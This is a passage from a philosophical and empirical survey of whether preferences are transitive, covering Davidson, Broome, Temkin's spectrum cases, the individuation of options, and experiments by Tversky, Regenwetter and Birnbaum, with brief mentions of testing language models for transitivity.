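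Two years later Davidson said he was making the sceptical point that we have no clear idea what would show decision theory to be false. He denied that he was calling the theory analytic, or part of what we mean by "prefers", and said he didn't understand such claims. Like his teacher W. V. O. Quine, he rejected a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. So he held the conceptual reading only in a loose form, in which transitivity helps to constitute the concept of preference but isn't true by definition.

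By 1985 Davidson had clearly settled on the weak version. In an essay of that year, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, a tenant prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, the medium house to a small one at $600, and the small house to the large one. Davidson imagines objecting, as he and his colleagues had about Mr S., that whichever house the tenant picks, he prefers another. The tenant replies that he will take the large house if all three are available, because he prefers the small house to the large one only when the medium one isn't on offer. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining what is irrational about this, and that an argument from sure losses would need "plenty of questionable assumptions".

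Davidson decides that he was wrong to try to make the tenant accept the principles of decision theory, since everyone who has attitudes already accepts them. Someone can still break them, but he is then breaking his own standards. An agent must comply "most of the time", but Davidson sets no limit in advance on the kinds and degrees of deviation that we can understand. He allows that someone can believe a proposition and also believe its negation, provided he doesn't put the two together. By analogy, someone could have three preferences that form a cycle, provided he never considered them together.

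The weak version leaves open how often people violate transitivity, and "largely transitive" is hard to define. Suppose a subject chooses between every pair of ten options, which contain 120 sets of three. If he tosses a coin for each choice, he will choose in a cycle on about 30 of those sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles. No pattern of choices among ten options can produce more than 40 cycles, so at least two-thirds of the sets will be free of cycles whatever he chooses. In this sense, even choices made by coin toss are "largely transitive". To make the weak version informative, a defender would have to put the number of cycles well below 30, and Davidson's argument doesn't supply a figure. Only an experiment could establish whether a particular person has no cycles, or three, or fifteen.

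Davidson also thought that the axioms add little to our explanations of what people do. His example was President Gerald Ford, who compromises on an energy bill because he wants the voters' favour and thinks a compromise will win it. We learn from this explanation what to expect of Ford, but almost nothing about anyone else. If the assumption that people are rational were the empirical law behind the explanation, we ought to learn something about people in general. On this account, to predict what an agent will do, we mainly need to know what it wants and believes, and how long those attitudes are likely to last.

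### Suppes's reply

In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985), who had collaborated with Davidson, argued that Davidson separated psychology from physics more sharply than is warranted. Davidson thought that physics could in principle become a closed and complete system of laws, while psychology can't escape standards of rationality. Suppes replied that physicists often study open systems and that their fundamental laws are statistical. In quantum mechanics, measuring a system disturbs it, much as asking Davidson's subjects to choose had changed their later choices. Physical theory is also incomplete, since no physicist has a theory of her own actions in setting up the apparatus. Suppes saw no reason to demand that psychologists have a full theory of how their subjects understand instructions.

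He added that psychology has precise statistical laws of its own. In one model of how children learn a mathematical concept, a child who hasn't yet learned it answers correctly with probability p, and on each trial has a probability c of learning it for good. Her chance of a correct answer on trial n is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹. If p is ½ and c is ⅕, her chance rises from 50 per cent on the first trial to 60 per cent on the second and about 80 per cent on the fifth.

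Suppes treated transitivity as an ordinary empirical question, and thought it hard to name one that psychologists had investigated more thoroughly. Davidson had pointed out that a man who takes an apple rather than a pear may really want whatever is red, or whatever is on his left. Suppes saw this as a standard problem of experimental design, which an experimenter can address by swapping the fruits round or using a green apple. Psychologists also study preferences among foods and sugar solutions in animals, which don't speak. Davidson couldn't count these as preferences in his sense, because he denied that creatures without language have beliefs or desires. Suppes found that hard to accept, and thought it natural to say that a dog waiting at the door expects its owner.

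Davidson's defenders can grant much of this. Suppes didn't discuss the comparison with length, which depends on a likeness between physics and psychology. If physicists also hold on to an idealised theory while they interpret their measurements, transitivity may be constitutive of preference in the same way as it is of length. Davidson's claim was that psychologists can't remove standards of rationality from the concepts of belief and desire, not that psychology is less precise than other sciences. He thought much research on perception was more precise than applied geology or meteorology.

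The point about experimental design is harder to answer. If the man takes the apple both before and after the experimenter swaps the fruits, she can conclude that he wanted the apple. She has to assume some coherence, for example that he didn't want the fruit on the left the first time and the fruit on the right the second, but she doesn't have to assume transitivity, which concerns three options. She could establish in the same way that he prefers the pear to a plum, and the plum to the apple. If she repeated all three comparisons in random order and he kept giving the same answers, it would be very unlikely that he was changing his mind. This is a fairly clear account of what should convince us that a man has cyclic preferences. A defender might object that an apple offered with a pear is a different option from an apple offered with a plum. He might also call the man's cycle a rare exception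 in a coherent mind, but then he would be admitting that cyclic preferences are possible.

### The historical criticism

Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, objects to how Davidson reached his view. In the 1950s, Davidson and Suppes treated rationality as an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in mechanics. If its predictions failed, they were prepared to revise either the formal model or their interpretation of it. After problems arose in the experiments, Davidson made rationality a condition of having attitudes at all.

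Davidson still held this view after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the systematic errors that result. They found, for example, that people reverse their preferences between the same gambles when an experimenter describes the outcomes as losses rather than gains. Kahneman and other colleagues later studied people's tendency to demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Lee says experimenters can use this tendency to make people express intransitive preferences. She compares Davidson to the scientists in Thomas Kuhn's history of science who rescue a failing theory with ad hoc changes. Her example is Davidson's proposal that the mind has partly separate compartments, so that a person can keep inconsistent attitudes apart.

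A defender has several answers. The experiment with Carlsmith counted against the assumption that preferences stay the same, not against transitivity. Lee herself notes that the subjects' growing consistency is some evidence for transitivity, at least in the longer term. Davidson did write that a single failure of transitivity makes the whole theory false, but he was writing about length, and Lee applies the sentence to preferences. In the same essay, he acknowledged that tests of decision theory seldom find perfect consistency. He also gave an early version of his paper on the divided mind as a lecture to British psychoanalysts in 1978, which suggests that he was responding more to Freud than to Kahneman and Tversky.

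Davidson had discussed one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments in 1976. Almost all their subjects preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000, but preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($400) to be more than half of u($1,000), and the second requires it to be less. These choices violate independence rather than transitivity, but the same question arises about what they show. Tversky pointed out that the contradiction disappears if winning nothing in the first choice also includes the disappointment of missing a certain $400. Davidson agreed that the data alone don't refute the theory. However, Tversky also warned that without some limit on such redescriptions, one can always make choices fit the axioms. Davidson never said how much inconsistency would have led him to give up his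 view, and Lee's complaint has force here.

### Rationality as a method

Lee prefers to treat rationality as a method of interpretation, and traces the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, Weber suggested working out what the traders would have done if they had acted rationally, and then attributing the difference between that and what they actually did to their emotions. This method doesn't require assuming that traders are usually rational.

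An interpreter who follows this methodological principle starts by assuming that an agent is rational, and revises that assumption if necessary to fit the evidence. The constitutive principle supports the same starting assumption, but it implies that an agent that isn't largely rational has no attitudes to interpret. If no rational interpretation fits, someone who follows the method can conclude that the agent has irrational preferences and describe them. Someone who accepts the constitutive principle can do this only if the agent is still largely rational, and otherwise must stop attributing preferences to it. The method is also easier to apply, since an interpreter can try it on anything, including an AI system, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

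Davidson's argument from interpretation mostly supports the method. Because a choice depends on both beliefs and desires, an interpreter has to assume something to infer either, but she needn't assume transitivity. As Lee explains, Kahneman and Tversky instead assumed that their subjects believed the probabilities stated in the problems, which let them test whether preferences obeyed the axioms. Davidson and Suppes's definitions prevented them from detecting some violations. They counted a subject as indifferent if he chose one gamble over another and later reversed his choice, so they couldn't have recorded a reversal of preference.

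The case for the constitutive principle rests on the claim that attitudes depend on their relations to one another. If that is right, a creature with no coherent pattern of attitudes has no preferences. But this argument supports coherence in general rather than transitivity in particular. Davidson denied that there is a definite, short list of basic principles of rationality, and he warned readers not to worry about whether he had drawn the line between constitutive principles and intelligible flaws in the right place. So an agent could violate transitivity quite often and still have preferences, as long as enough of its other attitudes and actions made sense.

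## The logic of "better than" and the problem of counting options

### What comparatives have in common

John Broome's argument concerns only transitivity and, unlike Davidson's, starts from grammar rather than minds. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", as "taller than" is of "tall", and Broome holds that every comparative of the form "more F than" is transitive. So if the soup is better than the salad, and the salad is better than the dessert, then the soup is better than the dessert.

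Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, support the general claim. A diner who accepts the first two comparisons and denies the third seems to contradict himself, and this doesn't depend on the comparisons being about food or goodness. They borrow an example in which someone invents the word "glof" and correctly says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

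A critic might offer "more westerly" as a cyclic comparative, since one could use it so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues reply that this use doesn't combine the ordinary meanings of "more" and "westerly", so it only looks like a comparative.

Dorr and colleagues call transitivity valid, meaning that every instance is necessarily true as long as the words keep the same meaning throughout. They don't claim that anyone who understands it must accept it, since they think the philosophers who deny that "better than" is transitive understand what they are saying. So even if Broome is right, someone who denies transitivity may be wrong about value without misusing a word.

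Dorr and colleagues also argue that comparatives are complete, so if two things can both be assessed for how good they are, one is at least as good as the other. Many ethicists reject this because they think some goods are too different to compare.

### From "better than" to "prefers"

Even if betterness is transitive, it doesn't follow that anyone's preferences are, because betterness is a relation between options and a preference is a state of a person. Connecting the two requires a further premise, usually that to prefer X to Y is to judge that X is better than Y. Thoma (2021) calls this view judgementalism.

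Cyclic preferences are still possible on this view. A teacher who meets three pupils on different days may believe that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben taller than Carla, and Carla taller than Ana. The logic of "taller than" guarantees that at least one of these beliefs is false, but she can hold all three. In the same way, someone can judge tea better than coffee, coffee better than cocoa, and cocoa better than tea.

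To criticise someone whose preferences are intransitive, we also need a premise about rationality. According to Broome's *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), rationality requires people to have no contradictory beliefs and to believe what obviously follows from their other beliefs. If preferences are judgements about what is better, anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa ought to prefer tea to cocoa. This is transitivity on the normative reading. The conceptual reading also requires that nobody can hold three inconsistent judgements at once, but even Davidson allowed that people can hold inconsistent beliefs if they don't put them together.

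Thoma proposes an alternative to judgementalism, on which an agent prefers X to Y if X is more desirable in light of all her relevant attitudes, whether or not she has made that judgement. "More desirable" is a comparative, so if Broome is right about comparatives, preferences in this sense are transitive as a matter of logic. But they are also harder to observe. A person's judgements and choices could both be cyclic while her preferences, which she had failed to work out, were transitive.

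None of these premises gives much support to completeness. Even if one of two careers must be at least as good as the other, a student may have no idea which one is. She then has no judgement about which is at least as good and so, according to judgementalism, no preference. Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, discusses an argument by the economist Michael Mandler that the usual defences of transitivity and completeness rely on different definitions of preference. The defence of transitivity treats preferences as judgements about what makes a person better off, since otherwise we could not say that a money pump harms her. The defence of completeness treats them as choices, which an agent can be forced to make.

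Mandler's example shows why we can't combine the two defences. An agent owns Z, which she judges better than X, and she has no view about how Y compares with either. If she has to choose, she may take X over Y and Y over Z, which forms a cycle with her preference for Z over X. But if she is free to keep what she has, she can decline to swap Z for Y, and so never end up with X. Her choices are complete but intransitive, and they do her no harm.

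### The spectrum cases

Some philosophers think that betterness itself isn't transitive. The main examples come from Rachels (1998), in *Counterexamples to the transitivity of better than*, and Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out one of Rachels's series:

- A: one year of excruciating agony;
- B: two years of slightly less intense pain;
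- C: four years of pain slightly less intense than in B;
- and so on, doubling each time, until Z: 2²⁵ years, or about 34 million, of something like the discomfort of a hangnail.

To many people A seems better than B, because B hurts almost as much as A and lasts twice as long. For the same reason B seems better than C, and so on down to Y and Z. If "better than" is transitive, A is better than Z, yet Z seems better than A.

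Temkin has put questions like these to lecture audiences around the world. He asks whether it would be better to have one pain, or a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then asks which of two very long lives would be better, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture that the victim afterwards forgets, or one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second. In one audience of about forty, everyone gave the usual answer to the first question, and all but one gave the usual answer to the second.

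These were informal polls, and Temkin asked the first question in general terms. Someone who went through the series one step at a time might find a step she rejects. People may also be bad at imagining millions of years. Temkin answers that one can build similar series from many people living at the same time, although those also depend on our grasp of very large numbers.

Temkin explains this by arguing that different factors matter in different comparisons. The length of two pains decides which is worse when they are almost equally intense, but hardly matters when one is torture and the other is an itch. On this view, which he calls "essentially comparative", how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with. On the rival "internal aspects" view, each outcome has its own value, which stays the same in every comparison.

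Fixed values don't guarantee transitivity either. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, imagines scoring three philosophers on their work:

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that one philosopher's work is better than another's if it scores higher on most of the three qualities. Dina is then better than Ellie (on depth and funniness), Ellie is better than Fumi (on depth and elegance), and Fumi is better than Dina (on elegance and funniness). This is a cycle, even though no score changes between comparisons. Muñoz doesn't recommend this rule, which ignores how far apart the scores are. If we add the scores instead, Dina has 11, Ellie 7 and Fumi 3, and there is no cycle. But the example shows that to derive transitivity from fixed values, we must also assume that overall goodness comes in single amounts,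 as height does.

Broome replies to Rachels and Temkin that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives, so their judgements about the series can't all be true. According to Nebel, Temkin grants that "better than" is transitive in one sense as a matter of logic or language, but thinks that in another sense it refers to an important normative relation that need not be transitive.

This limits what the argument from grammar can show. Even if "more westerly" isn't a real comparative, a plane can still fly west from Tokyo to Istanbul, on to New York and back to Tokyo. Likewise, suppose a patient had most reason to choose A over B, B over C, and so on down to Z, but also to choose Z over A. Learning that the word for this relation isn't "better" wouldn't help her choose.

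Nebel therefore offers an argument that doesn't assume transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every outcome in the series and supposes that this exactly offsets the agony in A, so that A is neither good nor bad overall. He also assumes that anything worse than something bad is bad.

1. D now contains eight years of severe pain and only three years of ecstasy, so D is bad.
2. E is worse than D, so E is bad too. The same reasoning applies to F and every later outcome, so Z is bad.
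3. A is worse than Z, so A is bad.

But A was supposed to be neutral. Rachels and Temkin could avoid this contradiction by claiming that an outcome that isn't bad can be worse than one that is bad, which is hard to believe. Nebel would rather give up one of the comparisons, though he isn't certain which. He tentatively suggests that the series is like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

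Nebel's argument is a good reason to think that betterness has no cycles, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences have none. If preferences are judgements about what is better, and Temkin's audiences would stand by their answer at every step, then most of those people have cyclic preferences, and Broome and Nebel have shown only that these people are mistaken. Davidson could reply that the audiences had never considered the judgements together, but Rachels and Temkin have, and they still find the judgements compelling.

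### Maurice's holiday

Broome also discussed a cycle that doesn't seem to involve any mistake. His example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is a man called Maurice, who can visit Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells it, Maurice has these preferences:

- home over Rome, because visiting cities bores him;
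- Rome over mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him;
- mountaineering over home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

He doesn't think choosing Rome over the mountains is cowardly, because a trip to Rome is cultured. So his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, where H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering.

Maurice can defend himself by pointing out that "staying at home" covers two options. Write Hᵣ for staying at home after refusing Rome, and Hₘ for staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering. Only Hₘ is cowardly. His preferences are then

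Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

which is a line with a different way of staying at home at each end, and transitivity holds.

Splitting options like this is sometimes plainly right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) includes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest picks one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But between the two apples, he politely takes the small one. Nobody would call him incoherent, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one.

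The trouble is that the same method removes every cycle. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Herb seems confused, but if we count "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" as different options, his preferences can also be ranked from best to worst.

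If we split every option by the alternative refused, transitivity no longer rules out anything. Three options A, B and C become six:

- A-refusing-B and B-refusing-A;
- B-refusing-C and C-refusing-B;
- C-refusing-A and A-refusing-C.

Transitivity restricts an agent's preferences only when two of them share an option, as when she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. When each option appears in just one comparison, no set of choices can violate the axiom. The experimenters of the 1950s knew that counting the same item as a different option each time the agent chooses has this effect. Assigning utility to whole histories does too, and this comes up later in arguments about AI.

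### Broome's limit on splitting

Broome calls this the problem of emptiness. He proposes that we may count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he calls such a difference a justifier. Equivalently, we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between any two that no justifier distinguishes.

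If it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing the mountains, Hₘ is worse than Hᵣ, and Maurice has a justifier. Herb presumably has none, because what he makes from his Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he turned down, so he must be indifferent between the two versions of buying Fiat. But he prefers one version to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the other version, so he violates transitivity after all.

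This limit brings in a substantive norm, a claim about what it is rational to care about. Many decision theorists follow the philosopher David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. On their view, rationality requires only that preferences fit together, so they can't say that Herb must be indifferent between two ways of buying Fiat. Broome used this as an argument against them. They must either allow any pattern of choices, or else limit splitting and accept that rationality involves more than consistency.

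James Dreier tried to find a limit that Hume's followers could accept, based only on Maurice's own attitudes. We ask Maurice to imagine that he has refused Rome and must choose between mountaineering and staying at home. Nobody could face that choice, but if Maurice says he would stay at home, he evidently cares about which alternative he refuses, and his preferences are rational. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, they are irrational.

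Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for other reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case, Rome is the option that needs splitting. She may prefer skiing to any way of staying at home and so fail Dreier's test, yet she seems as reasonable as Maurice. Dreier could test every possible split, but then people would have to consider a great many impossible choices to find out whether they were rational. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent, but provides no way to tell whether that description is legitimate.

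Filipović doubts that anyone can say which differences are justifiers. Suppose instead that Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying home because he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down the real thing. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a refused alternative. To decide whether they are justifiers, we already have to know whether it is rational to care about such feelings. Filipović would rather leave options unsplit and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

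An experimenter can test whether Maurice's preferences are transitive without settling what is rational, but she needs to know what he cares about, which she can check with new choices. If cowardice is the reason for his cycle, he should no longer prefer mountaineering to home once a doctor has advised him not to climb, because taking medical advice isn't cowardly. If he still prefers it, she has no good reason to split the option in that way. Transitivity then has empirical content, provided that she decides how to count the options before she sees the choices. Otherwise she could remove every cycle by adding a new split, and no choices could count against transitivity.

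### Piper on genuine preference

The philosopher Adrian Piper defends a conceptual claim about preference rather than betterness. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, she holds that transitivity, as usually written, is neither a law of logic nor a consequence of those laws. But she thinks it comes close to stating a conceptual truth about what it means to prefer one thing to another, so that someone who violates it has no genuine preferences among the options.

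These claims are compatible, because not every conceptual truth is a theorem of logic. Classical logic fixes the meanings of words such as "not", "and" and "all", but treats "prefers" like any other relation. An inference about preference is therefore logically valid only if it still holds when "prefers" is replaced by any other relation. Transitivity fails this test for "is the mother of": if Ann is the mother of Beth and Beth is the mother of Cora, Ann isn't the mother of Cora. So the transitivity of preference isn't a theorem. A conceptual truth depends on the meaning of a particular word. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what "bachelor" means, but it isn't a theorem, because logic doesn't distinguish "bachelor" from "plumber".

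In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, a chapter of the same volume, Piper explains why a cycle looks possible in the standard notation. Suppose we say that someone prefers F to G, that she prefers G to H, and that she prefers H to F. None of these statements is the denial of another. We get a contradiction only if we add that anyone who prefers F to G and G to H thereby prefers F to H, and so doesn't prefer H to F. Piper looks for a notation that would make the contradiction visible.

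Piper accepts the added premise because she thinks a genuine preference involves applying a rule consistently over time. Her example is Bertram, who prefers vegetables to rice and rice to beans. When he ranks rice above beans, he has to recognise the rice as the same food he ranked before, and remember that he put vegetables above it. Someone who does this, Piper thinks, also ranks vegetables above beans. People can still pick foods in a cycle, and they can contradict themselves when they speak. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she says that a person who keeps choosing in a cycle doesn't have the concept of a genuine preference, just as a person who keeps contradicting himself has no intelligible belief on the matter.

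Piper supports this by quoting Savage, who considered three cyclic preferences side by side and found that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". But "not any more" suggests that it was a preference until he compared it with the others. That fits the normative reading better and is consistent with Savage's habit of using the axioms to correct his own choices.

Memory and recognition also don't seem to be enough for transitivity. Temkin can remember every step of his series, recognise each pain when it recurs, and still rank the last above the first. To exclude him, Piper has to rely on the requirement that he rank the options consistently, and a critic will say that this requirement already includes transitivity. Even if Piper defined "genuine preference" to include transitivity, Herb would still buy Renault shares rather than Volkswagen, Volkswagen rather than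 Fiat, and Fiat rather than Renault. A broker who wanted to predict his orders would need to know about those dispositions, whatever Piper called them.

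## Testing transitivity in people and animals

Herb is imaginary, but an experimenter can look for real people with dispositions like his. Several researchers, including Davidson and Marschak, tested for cycles in people's preferences in the 1950s and early 1960s and found no significant ones. Amos Tversky suspected they had lacked a theory about where to look. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky 1969), he asked whether he could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

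### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each gamble on a card, showing the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. A 25-cent difference in prizes was therefore obvious, but a 1/24 difference in chances was hard to see. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances were close, and the better chance otherwise. He called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

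With these gambles, the rule produces a cycle for someone who treats chances as close if they differ by 1/24 but not if they differ by 4/24.

1. She prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, because in each pair the chances are close and the first gamble has the larger prize.
2. She prefers e to a, because their chances differ by 4/24 and e has the better one.

Mr S. and Baumann's Fred reason in much the same way about jobs and lunch.

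Tversky invited eighteen Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session. He kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair four times a session, which made twenty choices per pair. He mixed in other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

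The first subject chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. But he chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight subjects had cycles of this kind in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky predicted. By his calculation, five of the six were statistically significant.

We can't infer from these results how common such people are, because Tversky selected his subjects. The results can still show that some exist, since the twenty choices all came after the screening. How often cycles appear also depends on the gambles, so there is no single rate of intransitivity. Tversky gave 36 other students a shortened version of the task. Thirteen met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances differed by 2/24 at each step, and eight when the prizes differed by 10 cents.

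In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. None of the fifteen who took part in the main session realised that his preferences were intransitive. When Tversky showed one student his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". Most of the subjects said that people's preferences are transitive and should be. This fits Davidson's later view that people accept transitivity as a standard even when they break it.

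### Noisy choices

Tversky's first subject chose b over a in five of the twenty trials and a in the rest. Subjects in the experiments of the 1950s had also varied their choices between the same two options. Tversky therefore counted a person as preferring X to Y if he chose X more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes the weak stochastic transitivity that Davidson and Marschak had tested: if a person chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, he also chooses X over Z at least half the time.

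An agent can violate this condition and still have transitive preferences at every moment. Suppose that on each occasion she has one of three rankings, all equally likely.

| Ranking, best first | X or Y? | Y or Z? | X or Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ | X | Y | X |
| YZX | Y | Y | Z |
| ZXY | X | Z | Z |

She chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, though no row of the table contains one. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting. If three voters have these three rankings, each option loses to another by two votes to one.

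*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the nearer one. But she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her ranking of the places by distance changes with the day, as the table shows. Her choices over a term look cyclic, even though her ranking on any one day can't be.

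### The mixture model and the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer what they call a mixture model, in which a person may have different rankings at different times, as the adviser does. Each ranking has some probability, and P(XY), the probability of choosing X over Y, is the total probability of the rankings that put X above Y.

The model allows any probabilities for the rankings, but it still limits what an experimenter can observe. Whenever a ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z. The first two conditions must hold together at least P(XY) + P(YZ) − 1 of the time, so P(XZ) can't be smaller than that. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

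P(XY) + P(YZ) − P(XZ) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, so she only just satisfies the inequality. The inequality restates the limit that applied to the listener with three records. For up to five options, the model requires only that the choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities.

An adviser who chooses X over Y 90 per cent of the time, Y over Z 90 per cent and X over Z 70 per cent satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But no mixture of rankings could produce his choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. To fit a mixture, he would have to choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applies both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition to language models, and notes that neither implies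 the other.

### The 2011 reassessment

Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to re-examine Tversky's data and those of more than twenty other studies. Tversky's first subject chose gamble a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and a over e 15 per cent. The inequality requires 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 to be at most 1, but the total is 1.15. His choices violated six of the twenty inequalities that apply to five gambles, none by more than 0.15. With only twenty choices per pair, chance can easily move each of these percentages by ten points. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone who satisfied the model could produce a discrepancy this large about a third of the time.

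Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline. Tversky's own test was also faulty because it used a standard statistical distribution that doesn't apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. In the twenty years before the reassessment, over 600 publications cited Tversky and fewer than 25 cited the correction.

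The reassessment also covered 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Four violated the model significantly, about as many as chance would produce. The pooled data sets are the weakest part of the evidence, because pooling can hide cycles. If half of a group has a cycle and the other half has the reverse cycle, the group as a whole chooses each option in a pair half the time and satisfies every inequality. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averaging a language model's answers can likewise produce an order that its separate sets of answers lack.

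Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with eighteen students at the University of Illinois, whom they didn't screen. They raised Tversky's prizes to allow for inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made twenty choices for every pair. Of the 54 sets of results, only two violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student.

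This is good evidence that large, stable cycles are rare with gambles of this kind, but weaker evidence against small ones. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated the power of their test by simulating a thousand agents whose choice probabilities broke the inequalities, and the test detected about 77 per cent of them. An agent who broke the inequalities only slightly would be harder to detect.

As in the 1950s, the subjects also had to choose one gamble or the other, so someone with a preferential gap between a and b might pick more or less at random. Majority choices made this way often form cycles by chance. The version of the mixture model that Regenwetter and colleagues tested allows only strict rankings, so it assumes completeness as well as transitivity, and a person could fail it merely by having gaps. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting subjects report indifference, which separates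 it from preference, but subjects would also need a way to report a gap.

They also object to counting cycles, the obvious way to quantify Davidson's claim that preferences are "largely" transitive. Suppose someone ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 and prefers the larger number in every pair but one. If she prefers 0 to 2, she has one cycle, through 1. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, she has a hundred cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, reversing a single preference would make her preferences transitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, make a related criticism of a brain study that scored people on an "index of intransitivity" without any model of how they choose.

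### Birnbaum's reply

The triangle inequality is also an imperfect test, because someone can satisfy it with preferences that are cyclic at every moment, as Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. In a rounded version of his example, a woman has the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X two-thirds of the time and the reverse cycle one-third of the time. She therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. The adviser, whose preferences are always transitive, makes these choices at the same rates.

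To tell the two women apart, an experimenter has to look at the combination of choices each one makes. If the adviser answers all three questions on a Monday, her answers never form a cycle, whereas the other woman's always do. Birnbaum therefore recommends presenting every pair within a short block of trials and recording the whole pattern of answers.

He also allows for slips, since people misread gambles and press the wrong button. He estimates how often this happens by offering each pair twice in the same block. If a person slips with probability e on each choice, independently, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 18 per cent of the time, e is 0.1. A person with a fixed transitive ranking who slips this often on every pair would still choose in a cycle in about 9 per cent of blocks, so an occasional cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preferences.

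Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had applied this approach to gambles like Tversky's. According to Birnbaum, they estimated that only 1 per cent of their 327 participants were truly intransitive on the three gambles they analysed. He therefore largely agrees with the conclusion of the 2011 reassessment, though he rejects its method.

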